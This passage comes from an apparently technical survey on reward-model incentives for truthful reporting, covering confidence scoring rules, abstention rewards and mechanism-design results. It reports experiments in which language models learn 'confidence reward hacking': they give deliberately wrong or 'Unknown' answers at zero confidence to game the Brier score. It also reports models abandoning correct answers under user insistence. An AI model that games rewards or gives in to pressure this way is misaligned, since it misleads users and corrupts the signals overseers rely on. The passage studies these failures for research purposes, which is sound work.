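Nejati-Mehr and colleagues hold that whether a text is honest also depends on what the listener will do with it. In one of their cases, a careful speaker has read the weather report and believes it won't rain. She can honestly say so to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. But if the listener is planning a hike that rain would make dangerous, the same unhedged sentence is not fully honest, because she knows that she is sometimes wrong and that the listener would not want to rely on her belief. This is why the sets T(x, b) and M(x, b) depend on the prompt as well as the belief.

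They also hold that honesty comes in degrees, which is a reason to report a separate gain for each kind of misreport. A reward model could penalize false claims heavily and still reward omissions, since annotators can check a statement more easily than they can notice an omission. Readers could not tell from a single figure which kind of misreport produced the gain.

It is unclear whether one false sentence among forty makes a long answer a misreport. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025), which studies rewards for the sources that a language model summarizes, defines an approximate form of truthfulness that ignores deviations below a set fraction of a source's claims. This is convenient for proofs, but it could ignore a single false claim about a drug dose that matters more than the rest of the answer.

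Some texts belong in neither set. A high-scoring string of nonsense exposes a flaw in the reward model, but it isn't a misreport because it makes no claim. The definition also doesn't cover a reward that changes the belief itself. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues cite an argument by Owain Evans and others that a system required only to say what it believes has an incentive to believe whatever is useful to say. If training makes a model believe that a user's poor essay is good, its praise is no longer a misreport.

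### The units of the gain

A gain is the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores cancels out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows that this constant may differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 on one question therefore cannot be compared with a score of 2 on another.

The analyst can report this raw difference, divide it by the spread of scores among ordinary responses to the prompt, or convert it into the probability that an annotator would prefer the misreport. These choices rank questions differently:

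| Question | Best truthful score | Best misreport score | Spread (standard deviation) | Raw gain | Gain in spreads | Implied win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| B | −2 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 73% |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 | 99.3% |

The raw difference and the drift penalty τ together determine how strongly training favours the misreport. But raw differences are hard to compare between reward models, since developers may rescale the scores. If they double every score and τ, the raw difference doubles but the solution of the training problem stays the same.

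Dividing the gain by the spread of the sampled responses' scores removes the effect of rescaling the reward. It also suits training algorithms that divide by the spread, such as group relative policy optimization, which standardizes the scores of a batch of responses to each prompt. But the result depends on which responses the analyst samples, and it can become very large when they all score about the same.

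The win probability is the easiest to interpret, but only if the reward model fits the Bradley–Terry formula. It also compresses large gains. Gains of 5 and 10 points correspond to win probabilities of 99.3% and 99.995%, but with τ = 1 the first multiplies the odds of the misreport by about 148 and the second by about 22,000. Readers can calculate the other two measures from the raw gain if it is reported with τ and the spread.

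### From errors in the reward to a limit on the gain

If a learned reward is close to an incentive-compatible one at every response, its maximum gain must be small. Let r* be the incentive-compatible reward. For every prompt and belief, some truthful text t scores at least as high under r* as any allowed misreport m. Suppose the learned reward r differs from r* by at most η at every response. Then

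r(m) ≤ r*(m) + η ≤ r*(t) + η ≤ r(t) + 2η.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the incentive compatibility of r*. The best truthful text under r scores at least r(t), so no misreport gains more than 2η. The proof also works for expected rewards, since an average of errors cannot exceed the largest error. Balcan and colleagues use the same step for auctions. If every average reward in a sample is within some distance of its true value, the true maximum gain exceeds the measured one by at most twice that distance.

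The factor of 2 is necessary. If r* gives t and m equal scores, the learned reward can put t too low by η and m too high by η. If r* instead prefers t to every misreport by a margin d, the limit falls to 2η − d, and a learned reward with η no larger than d/2 is exactly incentive compatible. (Even a small gain may come from a large lie.)

The bound depends on the target r* being incentive compatible. If r* has a maximum gain from misreporting of ε*, the same steps give a bound of ε* + 2η. A reward model that reproduced annotators' preferences perfectly would have η = 0, but if the annotators prefer flattery to correction, its maximum gain would still be the ε* of their preferences.

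The error must also be small at every response. Developers normally measure average error, which can be small even when the error at one response is large. Suppose a base policy is equally likely to write any of 10,000 responses to a prompt, half of them truthful. The ideal reward is 1 for each truthful response and 0 for each untruthful one. The learned reward matches it on all but one untruthful response, which it scores 21. The average error is only 0.0021, yet the gain from misreporting is 20. In the exact solution with a drift penalty of τ = 2, that one response makes up nearly three-quarters of the trained model's answers. If the base policy were less likely to write that response, the average error would be even smaller, but the gain would still be 20.

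### Incentives and behaviour

The maximum gain is a property of a reward, but some researchers apply the term "incentive compatible" to a language model's behaviour. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, call a model internally incentive compatible if its reports respond to evidence but not to pressure. In their test, a model receives clues about a hidden fact. The clues' stated reliabilities determine the correct probability exactly. A user then disagrees with the model's answer. The prompt presents the disagreement either as testimony from a reliable source, which should count as evidence, or as insistence, which should not.

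When the user insisted, the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models changed its answer 91% of the time and the larger one 77%. Changing the style or the user's prestige had no effect. The larger model also changed its answer 54% of the time when a user described as no better than chance disagreed. When the clues themselves pointed to a different answer, both models nearly always updated correctly.

These rates don't measure a gain, because the test doesn't involve a reward. A model might give in to pressure because of habits from its pretraining text, even if its reward never scored this behaviour favourably. A reward might also score the behaviour highly but have no effect on a model that hasn't yet been trained on it. Measuring both the reward and the behaviour, before and after training, would help to show whether the reward is responsible.

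Yang and Yeung also tried to correct the behaviour. In one method, they ran the model on a copy of the prompt without the pressure, then used its internal activations to steer its answer to the original. The larger model then resisted pressure and updated on evidence in all 300 test cases, but the method requires someone to identify and remove the pressure first. A version that needed no second prompt resisted pressure 73% of the time and updated on evidence 97% of the time. When they trained the model only to resist, it held firm against every new phrasing of the pressure but updated on evidence just 1% of the time. A reward given only for standing firm would have a large maximum gain, because a model persuaded by good evidence would score higher by repeating an answer it no longer believed.

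## Rewards for stated confidence, where the gain can be calculated

For most rewards on text, an analyst can only estimate the gain from misreporting, but one kind of training allows an exact calculation. In this training, a language model answers a question and states its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. A program compares the answer with a known solution, and the reward depends only on c and whether the answer is right. The model's type is p, the probability that its best answer is right.

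### False confidence

Under Brier's rule, a right answer earns −(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². A model that gives its best answer has an expected reward of

R(c, p) = −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The choice of c affects only the last term, so stating c instead of p lowers the expected reward by exactly (c − p)². The forecaster who believed there was a 70% chance of rain therefore lost 0.04 by saying 90%, and would have lost the same amount by saying 50%. If misstating confidence is the only misreport allowed, the maximum gain is zero.

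### Deliberately wrong answers

A weather forecaster can't change whether it rains, but a language model chooses the answer that the program will check. It can give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0, and receive no Brier penalty. If it instead gives its best answer and honestly states its probability p of being right, its expected penalty is p(1 − p). The gain from deliberately answering wrongly is therefore p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9.

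Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, saw a model learn to do this. They started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which they had already trained to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. It got 63% right. When they trained it further on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero because it gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. In a second run, they applied the same reward only to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence, so the training could not reinforce wrong answers. Accuracy stayed at 62%.

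### A bonus for right answers

Damani and colleagues' main proposal adds 1 point to the Brier score when the answer is right. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)², so an honest model earns p² on average. The model now does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real confidence in it.

They also prove a more general condition. Suppose the bonus is λ and the penalty is S(c, 1) for a right answer and S(c, 0) for a wrong one, where S is a proper scoring rule. Honest effort is optimal if and only if

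S(c, 1) − S(c, 0) ≤ λ  for every c.

In other words, a right answer must never earn less than a wrong one at the same confidence. If this holds, a model that plans to give a wrong answer at confidence c loses no expected reward by giving its best answer at that confidence instead. Changing its confidence to p then cannot lower its expected reward, because the rule is proper. For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2c, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has a penalty of −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. These differ by about 4.6 at a confidence of 1%, and the difference grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no bonus is large enough.

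Training with the Brier version lowered accuracy only slightly. On HotpotQA, the model got 62.1% right, against 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03, against 0.37 for the correctness-only model. On mathematics problems, accuracy was 72.7% against 72.9%, and calibration error was 0.10 against 0.26. On six datasets unlike HotpotQA, the HotpotQA-trained model's calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of the correctness-only model but still large.

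Damani and colleagues also tested the logarithmic version. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. With the logarithmic score, it answered −1 at confidence 0 on nearly every question, while with the Brier score it predicted 34% of draws correctly. Under the logarithmic version, a model with a 34% chance of being right earns about −0.30 on average if it predicts a draw and states its confidence honestly, and 0 if it answers −1 at confidence 0.

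The same reward caused no collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the data and model size. But their HotpotQA test supplied all the relevant paragraphs, so it may have missed a collapse that occurs only on hard questions.

The gain also depends on the weight k on the Brier penalty. If the bonus is 1, an honest model earns p − kp(1 − p), while a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 earns nothing. The wrong answer earns more when k(1 − p) exceeds 1. With k = 2 and p = 0.3, the honest model earns 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, so the gain from answering wrongly is 0.12. The maximum gain over all p is (k − 1)²/(4k) for k above 1, which is 0.125 for k = 2.

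### Conditions for a reward that cannot be hacked

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, use the term *confidence reward hacking* for answering wrongly on purpose so that a low confidence is accurate. They generalize the earlier result by letting the bonus vary with the stated confidence. A right answer earns f(c) and a wrong one g(c), where both functions are smooth. They call such a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

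- Interpretability: f rises with confidence and g falls.
- Proper scoring: for every p, the expected reward is highest when c = p.
- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest model, p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p), rises with p.

The best-effort condition is needed because a model can always lower its own chance of success. If it has a 60% chance of being right, it can reduce this to 20% by answering nonsense two-thirds of the time. Doing so would increase its expected reward if models that report their confidence honestly received more at 20% than at 60%. Tan and colleagues prove that interpretability follows from proper scoring, so the interpretability condition is redundant.

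A weak version of the definition allows ties. Their theorem states that a reward is weakly non-hackable if and only if there is a function h such that

f′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) = c × h(c),

h is never positive, and f is at least as large as g as c approaches 0. If h is always negative, the reward is non-hackable in the strict sense.

The function h describes how sharply the reward penalizes miscalibration at each level of confidence. As a model's confidence c rises, its expected reward changes at the rate (c − p)h(c). If h is negative, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and falls afterwards. For the Brier score with weight k, h is −2k everywhere. The requirement on f and g concerns only confidences near 0. As confidence increases from there, f rises and g falls, so if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one near 0, it also does so at every higher confidence.

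Tan and colleagues tested the rewards in this table and classified each as hackable or not. The gains in the last column follow from the formulas.

| Reward | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Maximum gain from a deliberately wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss | ln c | ln(1 − c) | 0.69 |
| Brier score | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.25 |
| Log-k | 1 + k ln c | k ln(1 − c) | 0.31 for k = 1; about 0.001 for k = 0.19 |
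| Brier-k | 1 − k(1 − c)² | −kc² | 0.125 for k = 2; 0 for k up to 1 |
| Brier–log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 0 |
| Overconfidence-k | [(k + 1) ln(1 + kc) − kc] / A | [ln(1 + kc) − kc] / A | 0 |
| Underconfidence-k | [kc + ln(1 − kc/(1 + k))] / B | [kc + (k + 1) ln(1 − kc/(1 + k))] / B | 0 |

(A is (k + 1) ln(k + 1) − k and B is k − ln(1 + k). They make a fully confident right answer worth 1.)

Log-k is classified as hackable for every k, but with k = 0.19 a model can gain at most about a thousandth of the bonus. In the experiments, models could not gain even that much, because they stated confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the program converted to a value between about 0.005 and 0.995. With k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a right answer earns more than a wrong one at all of these values.

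Rewards with zero gain also differ in which errors they penalize most. Correctness-only is weakly non-hackable only because it ignores confidence, so a model loses nothing by always reporting 100%. The Brier score penalizes overstatement and understatement equally. The Brier–log hybrid penalizes overstatement more, so a model that is 70% sure loses about 0.13 by reporting 90% and about 0.05 by reporting 50%. Overconfidence-k penalizes understatement more, and becomes more like correctness-only as k grows.

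### Training experiments

Tan and colleagues used these rewards to train three small models, Qwen 2.5 (3B), Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B). They used two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA. In the modified version, they removed two of the ten paragraphs supplied with each question. Easy questions kept both relevant paragraphs, medium ones lost one, and hard ones lost both, so the model had to rely on information learned in earlier training. The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen 2.5 answered correctly after training on each dataset.

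| Test questions | Correctness only | Brier-1 | Brier-2 | Log-1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 63.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath | 42.4 | 40.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 0.0 |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

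Without a bonus for right answers, the model gave up on every dataset. With a bonus, the results for modified HotpotQA follow the formula closely. Under Brier-2, the model gets a higher reward by giving up on questions it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. Accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions but by more than half on hard ones. Under Log-1, the threshold is about 65%, and accuracy fell much further. Some of the trained model's responses were just "Unknown" with confidence 0.

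Other results fit less well. On the hardest third of BigMath, Qwen 2.5 got 32% right under both Brier-2 and correctness-only, although a model with a 32% chance of success would gain about 0.12 by giving up. Accuracy may hide some of the effect, since it hardly falls when the model gives up on questions it almost always gets wrong. On modified HotpotQA, Gemma 4's accuracy was 30% under Brier-2 and 42% under Log-1, the reverse of the expected order, since Log-1 has the larger maximum gain and the higher threshold. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

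A larger chance of success removes the incentive, which may be why Qwen 3 didn't collapse on DeepMath. It got 69% right under Brier-2 and 79% under Log-1, though formatting errors make some comparisons on that dataset unreliable.

The rewards with zero gain mostly matched the accuracy of correctness-only training. One exception was the Brier–log hybrid, which reached only 26% accuracy on DeepMath with Qwen 2.5, so a reward that gives no incentive to answer wrongly can still train a model poorly. Calibration mostly varied as the theory predicts. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 percentage points after correctness-only training, by 18 under Overconfidence-1000 and by 2 under Brier-1, and was 4 points below its accuracy under Underconfidence-4.

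### Saying "I don't know"

Under many rewards for answering questions, a model doesn't state a confidence, so it can express doubt only by abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Abstaining then earns 0, while a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average. For a model that ought to say "I don't know", the gain from guessing is therefore p, so guessing is worthwhile even with a 5% chance of being right.

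*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected gain from answering rather than abstaining is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Answering therefore loses 0.4 on average when the model has a 30% chance of being right, and gains 0.2 when it has a 60% chance.

They compared this three-way reward with a binary reward that gives −1 for both errors and abstentions. They trained with group relative policy optimization, which reinforces the responses that score above their group's average. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the binary reward scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from the group. The three-way reward scores the abstentions higher, so training reinforces them. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest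 under either reward.

The results for Llama 3.1 (8B) on CRAG, a set of factual questions, show the difference. In this test the model could also consult retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Across four such datasets, the three-way reward produced 37 more abstentions per 100 questions than the binary one, with about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones. Roughly one in five of the answers it replaced with abstentions would have been right, well below the 50% above which guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

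That 50% threshold follows from the size of the penalty. Tan and colleagues describe a more general rule, credited to Kalai and colleagues, in which the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t) and a model does best to answer only if p is above t. A developer who wants answers only above 90% confidence needs a penalty of 9. If the penalty is 1 instead, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.6 in expected reward by answering when the developer wants it to abstain.

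Rewards for stated confidence are closely related to threshold rewards, because a confidence of 70% can be read as a decision to answer under every threshold below 70% and abstain under every higher one. Tan and colleagues prove that every weakly non-hackable reward is a weighted sum of these threshold rewards, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. Giving each threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t) produces the Brier score with a bonus of 1 for right answers.

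This makes it less clear whether giving up is a misreport. Under Brier-2, a model that says "Unknown" with confidence 0 whenever it has less than a 50% chance of being right behaves much like one trained by Wei and colleagues. Tan and colleagues explain how to build such a reward deliberately, for uses where speculation would do more harm than silence. "Unknown" earns the same 0 as a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0, so if it counts as a truthful report for a model that is 30% sure, the gain of 0.12 disappears. But Brier-2 gives the model no reason to prefer "Unknown" to an invented answer at confidence 0, whereas the three-way reward deducts a point for the invented answer.

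### Answers that the grader wrongly accepts

Allowing deliberately wrong answers raises the Brier score's maximum gain from zero to 0.25. The bonus brings it back to zero only if the grader is reliable. In the calculations so far, p is the probability that the grader accepts the answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is true. On HotpotQA, for example, Tan and colleagues accept any answer whose words overlap enough with the reference answer's.

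The evaluator in the earlier example accepts the wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. Under the Brier score with a bonus of 1, a model that knows this earns 0.7² = 0.49 by giving the wrong answer with 70% confidence, and 0.09 by giving the right answer with 30% confidence. The gain is 0.4, the same as when the reward was 1 for acceptance, and the model's stated confidence would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who relied on the same evaluator. The problem is harder to detect when the reward depends on verdicts that nobody can check. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident wording would fail even the narrowest test, because false confidence alone would raise the score.

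## What a small gain says about how truthful the reports will be

A model trained on a reward under which lying can gain almost nothing may still lie often. For example, if a reward gives every response one point, no misreport earns more than the truth, so the maximum gain is zero under every definition, but every lie earns as much as the truth. Rewarding only correctness has the same flaw for stated confidence, because the reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model states.

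### What a misreport costs

The maximum gain ε needs a companion number, the least reward that a misreport of a given size loses. Let d(θ, m) be the size of the misreport m for type θ, such as the difference between a stated probability and the real one. The companion measure is

L(s) = min of U(θ, θ) − U(θ, m), over every type θ and every report m with d(θ, m) ≥ s.

If L(s) is positive, every misreport of size s or more loses at least L(s), so the best report is within s of the truth. If L(s) is negative, some misreport of size s or more earns a higher reward than the truthful report. When s is 0, the minimum includes the truthful report, and L(0) = −ε. For the constant reward, L(s) is zero for every s.

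Tan and colleagues call this loss, for a single belief p and stated confidence c, the *miscalibration penalty*. L(s) is the smallest such penalty over all beliefs. For the Brier score, L(s) = s², so misstating confidence by 20 percentage points always loses 0.04.

Three of the rewards in the experiments have zero gain but different values of L. Misstating confidence by 20 points can lower the expected reward by as little as 0 under correctness-only, 0.004 under Overconfidence-1000 and 0.04 under Brier-1, on a scale where a fully confident right answer earns 1. On BigMath, the smaller this minimum loss, the more overconfident Qwen 2.5 was after training. This result comes from one small model on one dataset, but ε could not have predicted the order because it is zero for all three rewards.

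For ordinary text, the analyst has to choose a measure of a misreport's size, such as the number of false claims or whether the misreport changes the main answer. L(s) is only as meaningful as that measure.

### A reward close to the Brier score

Suppose a network learns to imitate the Brier score, and its reward is within η of the real score for every stated confidence and either outcome. Its expected reward, R̂, is then within η of the expected Brier reward, R. A model with real probability p that states c instead gains

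R̂(c, p) − R̂(p, p) ≤ R(c, p) − R(p, p) + 2η = 2η − (c − p)².

The first step allows for an error of η at each of the two reports, as in the earlier 2η bound. The second step uses the Brier penalty for misstating confidence. The gain can be positive only if (c − p)² is less than 2η, so the best report is at most √(2η) from the truth. With η = 0.02, this limit is 20 percentage points.

For example, the network might add 0.02 to the Brier score when the stated confidence is 90% and subtract 0.02 otherwise. A model that is 76% sure then gains 0.04 − 0.14² ≈ 0.02 by overstating its confidence by 14 points. Every model that is between 70% and 100% sure scores highest by reporting 90%, so a reader couldn't distinguish a belief of 71% from one of 99%.

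An error that changes smoothly with the reported confidence does less damage. If the error rises steadily from −0.02 at a reported confidence of 0 to +0.02 at 1, the best report is 2 percentage points too high and gains 0.0004. The largest error is the same size as in the first case, where the error changes abruptly between neighbouring reports.

Because of the square root, halving the largest possible misstatement requires an error a quarter as large. Guaranteeing reports within 1 point of the truth requires η = 0.00005, on a score with a range of 1. Other smooth scoring rules have a similar problem, because the expected reward levels off at the truth and small misstatements reduce it very little.

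### People under a truthful rule

Experiments on people suggest that penalties this weak may not produce truthful reports even when the rule has no error. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied the binarized scoring rule, which rewards people with a chance of winning a prize. A person who reports probability q wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. This is the Brier score plus 1, so honest reporting maximizes the chance of winning. Because there is only one prize, this holds whether or not the person dislikes risk.

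Experimenters told University of Pittsburgh students the probability that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one. In each of ten rounds, the students first reported that probability, with $8 at stake. Because the experimenters had supplied the right answer, they could identify false reports without guessing what anyone believed. All the students read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group of about 60 could see how each possible report would affect that chance, while another group of 60 could not.

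| What participants saw | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Of the participants shown the figures, 85% misreported at least once, and their false reports tended towards 50%. A fourth group, with 60 participants, started without the figures but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

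A report nearer 50% might appeal to participants because it gives them a better chance of winning if the less likely colour turns out to be correct. A participant who knows that the chance of red is 80% has an 84% chance of winning if she reports it. If she reports 70% instead, her overall chance falls to 83%, which costs her 8 cents on average. But her chance of winning if the urn is blue rises from 36% to 51%, while her chance if it is red falls only from 96% to 91%. Some participants said afterwards that they had played safe in this way. When participants had the calculator, which showed the overall chance of winning for any report, their reports no longer tended towards 50%, but many were still false.

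Danz and colleagues also ran a version in which people didn't report a belief. They offered 162 people the same pairs of chances as plain lotteries and told them how likely each chance in a pair was to count. Most people did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the chance of red was 20%, about half chose a pair that matched a report closer to 50%.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of weak penalties, because the penalty was the same in every group and the students who saw no figures were mostly truthful. But they show that a penalty of a few cents was too small to outweigh whatever attracted the others to the centre. These errors can also change a study's conclusions. In an online experiment with 142 students, men put their chance of ranking first in an arithmetic contest about 15 points higher than women with the same performance did. When participants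 could see the payoff figures, the gap was 4 points and not statistically different from zero.

A language model doesn't have $8 at stake, but other pressures can outweigh a small penalty in its training. For instance, with a drift penalty of τ = 0.1, a misreport that loses 0.01 in reward has its odds lowered by only about a tenth in the exact solution.

As one remedy, Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise reports and making the incentives steeper. Suppose the report only has to say whether a probability p exceeds 30%. "Yes" earns 0.7 if the event happens and −0.3 if it does not, while "no" earns nothing. The expected reward for "yes" is p − 0.3, so a wrong answer reduces the expected reward by the distance between p and the threshold, whereas the Brier score penalizes the square of a misstatement. With a reward error of η = 0.02, lying can increase the reward only when p is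 within 4 percentage points of the threshold, while under the Brier score the same error can reward a misstatement of up to 20 points. The reader learns less about p but can rely more on the answer.

### Incentive and harm

A large gain can come from a small misreport. If a reward model adds 5 points whenever a stated percentage is odd, a model that is 70% sure gains 5 points by saying 71%. The maximum gain is large, but the report misleads the reader by only one percentage point. A large gain may also belong to a type that almost never occurs, such as a belief about a question that almost nobody asks.

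Even in markets, the rule with the smallest maximum gain does not necessarily produce the most truthful bids. Lubin and Parkes (2012), in *Quantifying the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms via Metrics on Payoff Distributions*, simulated exchanges in which traders buy and sell bundles of goods. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule is strategyproof but pays out more than it collects, so they compared rules that balance the budget by giving traders smaller discounts. Under these rules, a trader's maximum gain from misreporting is the difference between the strategyproof discount and the one she receives.

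The Threshold rule makes the largest of these gains as small as possible. The largest gain averaged about 10% of the total surplus from trade under this rule, compared with 35% under another rule, called the Small rule. But in the equilibria that Lubin and Parkes computed, traders distorted their bids least under the Small rule, which also produced the most efficient trades. The gains of all traders added up to about 59% of the surplus under both rules, but the Small rule distributed them less evenly, so it may have left most traders with little reason to misreport. The equilibria are approximate, because no practical method could compute exact ones.

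In the opposite case, a tiny gain has serious consequences. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in a proof. (BIC, for Bayesian incentive compatible, is the exact form of the ex-interim condition.) A seller has two items, and only the first buyer knows which is better. She values the better item at 1 + ε and the other at 1. The second buyer values the better item at 2 and the other at 0. The seller asks the first buyer which item is better, sells that item to the second buyer for 2, and sells the other to the first buyer for 1.

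If the first buyer lies, she gets the better item for the same price and gains ε. The second buyer pays 2 for something worthless to him, and the total value of the allocation falls from 3 to 1 + ε. The harm is almost the same even if ε is only a hundredth of a cent. A language model answering a question is in a similar position to the first buyer, because the reader relies on information only the model has.

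Conitzer and colleagues also point out that small gains don't rule out strategic behaviour. An agent may easily discover a reliable way to profit, for instance by taking part repeatedly. The usual defence of a small ε, that the gain from lying isn't worth the effort of working out how to lie, is then weak.

### Converting a small gain into none

Mechanism designers have found ways to eliminate a small gain from misreporting. Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011), in *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design*, proved that a seller can convert an auction with a maximum ex-interim gain of ε into an exactly truthful one with a revenue loss of order √ε.

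Their method adds a preliminary auction for each bidder. The seller draws simulated copies of the bidder, called *replicas*, from the distribution of her possible types. She competes with them for *surrogates*, which the seller draws from a slightly modified version of the same distribution. The surrogate she wins then bids for her in the original auction. A surrogate's value to her is the expected value of the goods it will win, minus the price it will pay. The preliminary auction uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, so she does best by reporting her type truthfully.

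Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues (2019) explain the intuition in *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction*. A bidder might prefer the outcome that another type would receive, so the procedure lets her pick a more favourable type, her surrogate, to compete for her. In effect, the procedure submits the profitable misreport for her. In the version they describe, her surrogate has the same distribution as her real type, so the other bidders face the same competition as if everyone had been truthful.

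To make surrogates attractive, the seller discounts the original prices by a fraction k. With one item, values between 0 and 1, and no rounding of values, an auction that earned R still earns at least

(1 − k)R − ε/k.

Setting k = √ε limits the loss to √ε × (R + 1). If ε is 0.0001 and R is at most 1, the seller loses no more than 0.02.

Early versions of this method could take exponential time because the seller had to compute exactly how much each replica would gain from each surrogate. Estimating these values from samples is not enough, since even a tiny error can give bidders a new reason to lie. Cai and colleagues instead use a randomized procedure that selects surrogates with exactly the right probabilities without first computing the values. It runs in polynomial time and loses revenue of order n√ε, where n is the number of bidders.

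Conitzer and colleagues change the outcomes and prices directly. Suppose a buyer has 100 equally likely types. Ninety-nine of them value a basic product at 1 and a premium one at 0, while the last values the basic product at 1 + ε and the premium one at 10. The seller charges 1 for the basic product and 10 for the premium one. The last type would gain ε by claiming to be one of the others, so the seller cuts the premium price to 10 − ε. This removes the incentive to misreport and costs the seller ε/100 on average.

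In harder cases, a discount for one type gives the next type a reason to misreport, so that type needs a larger discount. The second type may need a discount of ε, the third 2ε, and so on. The total loss can therefore be on the order of the number of types times ε, and no method that preserves the total value of the allocation can always do better. When a group of types forms a cycle in which each prefers the next one's outcome, the procedure rotates the outcomes among them until the cycle is gone.

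A small average gain is not enough for this conversion. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with m types where one very rare type can gain m by lying, though the average gain is only about ε. Removing that gain requires a large discount, which then tempts types that make up about half the population. The seller therefore loses at least m/2 on average, however small ε is.

### What a language-model reward would need

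Some of the theorems' assumptions are easy to meet. The theorems require payments that add to or subtract from the agent's reward, which a developer can make by adjusting the score freely. They also require that nobody expects to lose by taking part, which hardly matters for a model that can't decline to be trained. The assumption that bidders are independent holds automatically when there is only one bidder.

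The types are more difficult, because the developer would have to list the possible beliefs and know, or be able to sample, how often each occurs. This is practical for 101 levels of confidence, where the bound on the loss would be 101ε, but not for everything a model might believe about an open question. The loss would also have to be redefined, since a reward model produces no revenue. The developer would care instead about how far the converted reward departed from the original ranking of answers.

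Bidders care only about the goods and the price, so a surrogate's misreporting doesn't matter to them. But a language model's report is also the product that the reader receives. If a surrogate replaced an honest answer with a higher-scoring false one, the reader would receive a false answer even though the model would gain nothing by lying.

The theorems also don't cover agents whose information affects what an outcome is worth to others. In the two-item example, Conitzer and colleagues prove that every exactly truthful mechanism earns at least 0.5 − ε/2 less than the original 3. A model that informs a reader is such an agent if the reader's benefit counts as part of the outcome.

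Finally, auctions can separate types because different bidders value the same outcome differently, but a reward model gives a response the same score whatever the language model believes. Suppose two models see the same X-ray, and one reasonably believes it shows a fracture while the other reasonably believes it does not. Exact incentive compatibility requires the best "fracture" answer to score at least as high as the best "no fracture" answer for the first model, and the reverse for the second. The two scores must therefore be equal, so neither model has a reason to be truthful. The reward can give them one only if it depends on something their beliefs help to predict, such as the result of a later scan.

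## Searching for profitable misreports in reward models

Scoring one text with a reward model takes a fraction of a second, but a question has too many possible answers to score them all, so finding the maximum gain requires a search. The simplest search changes one phrase in an answer and compares the two scores, while the strongest trains a language model to write answers that score as high as possible. Researchers have tried both, and several methods in between. Most were looking for flaws of any kind, so only some of their results are relevant to misreporting.

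### Editing the stated confidence

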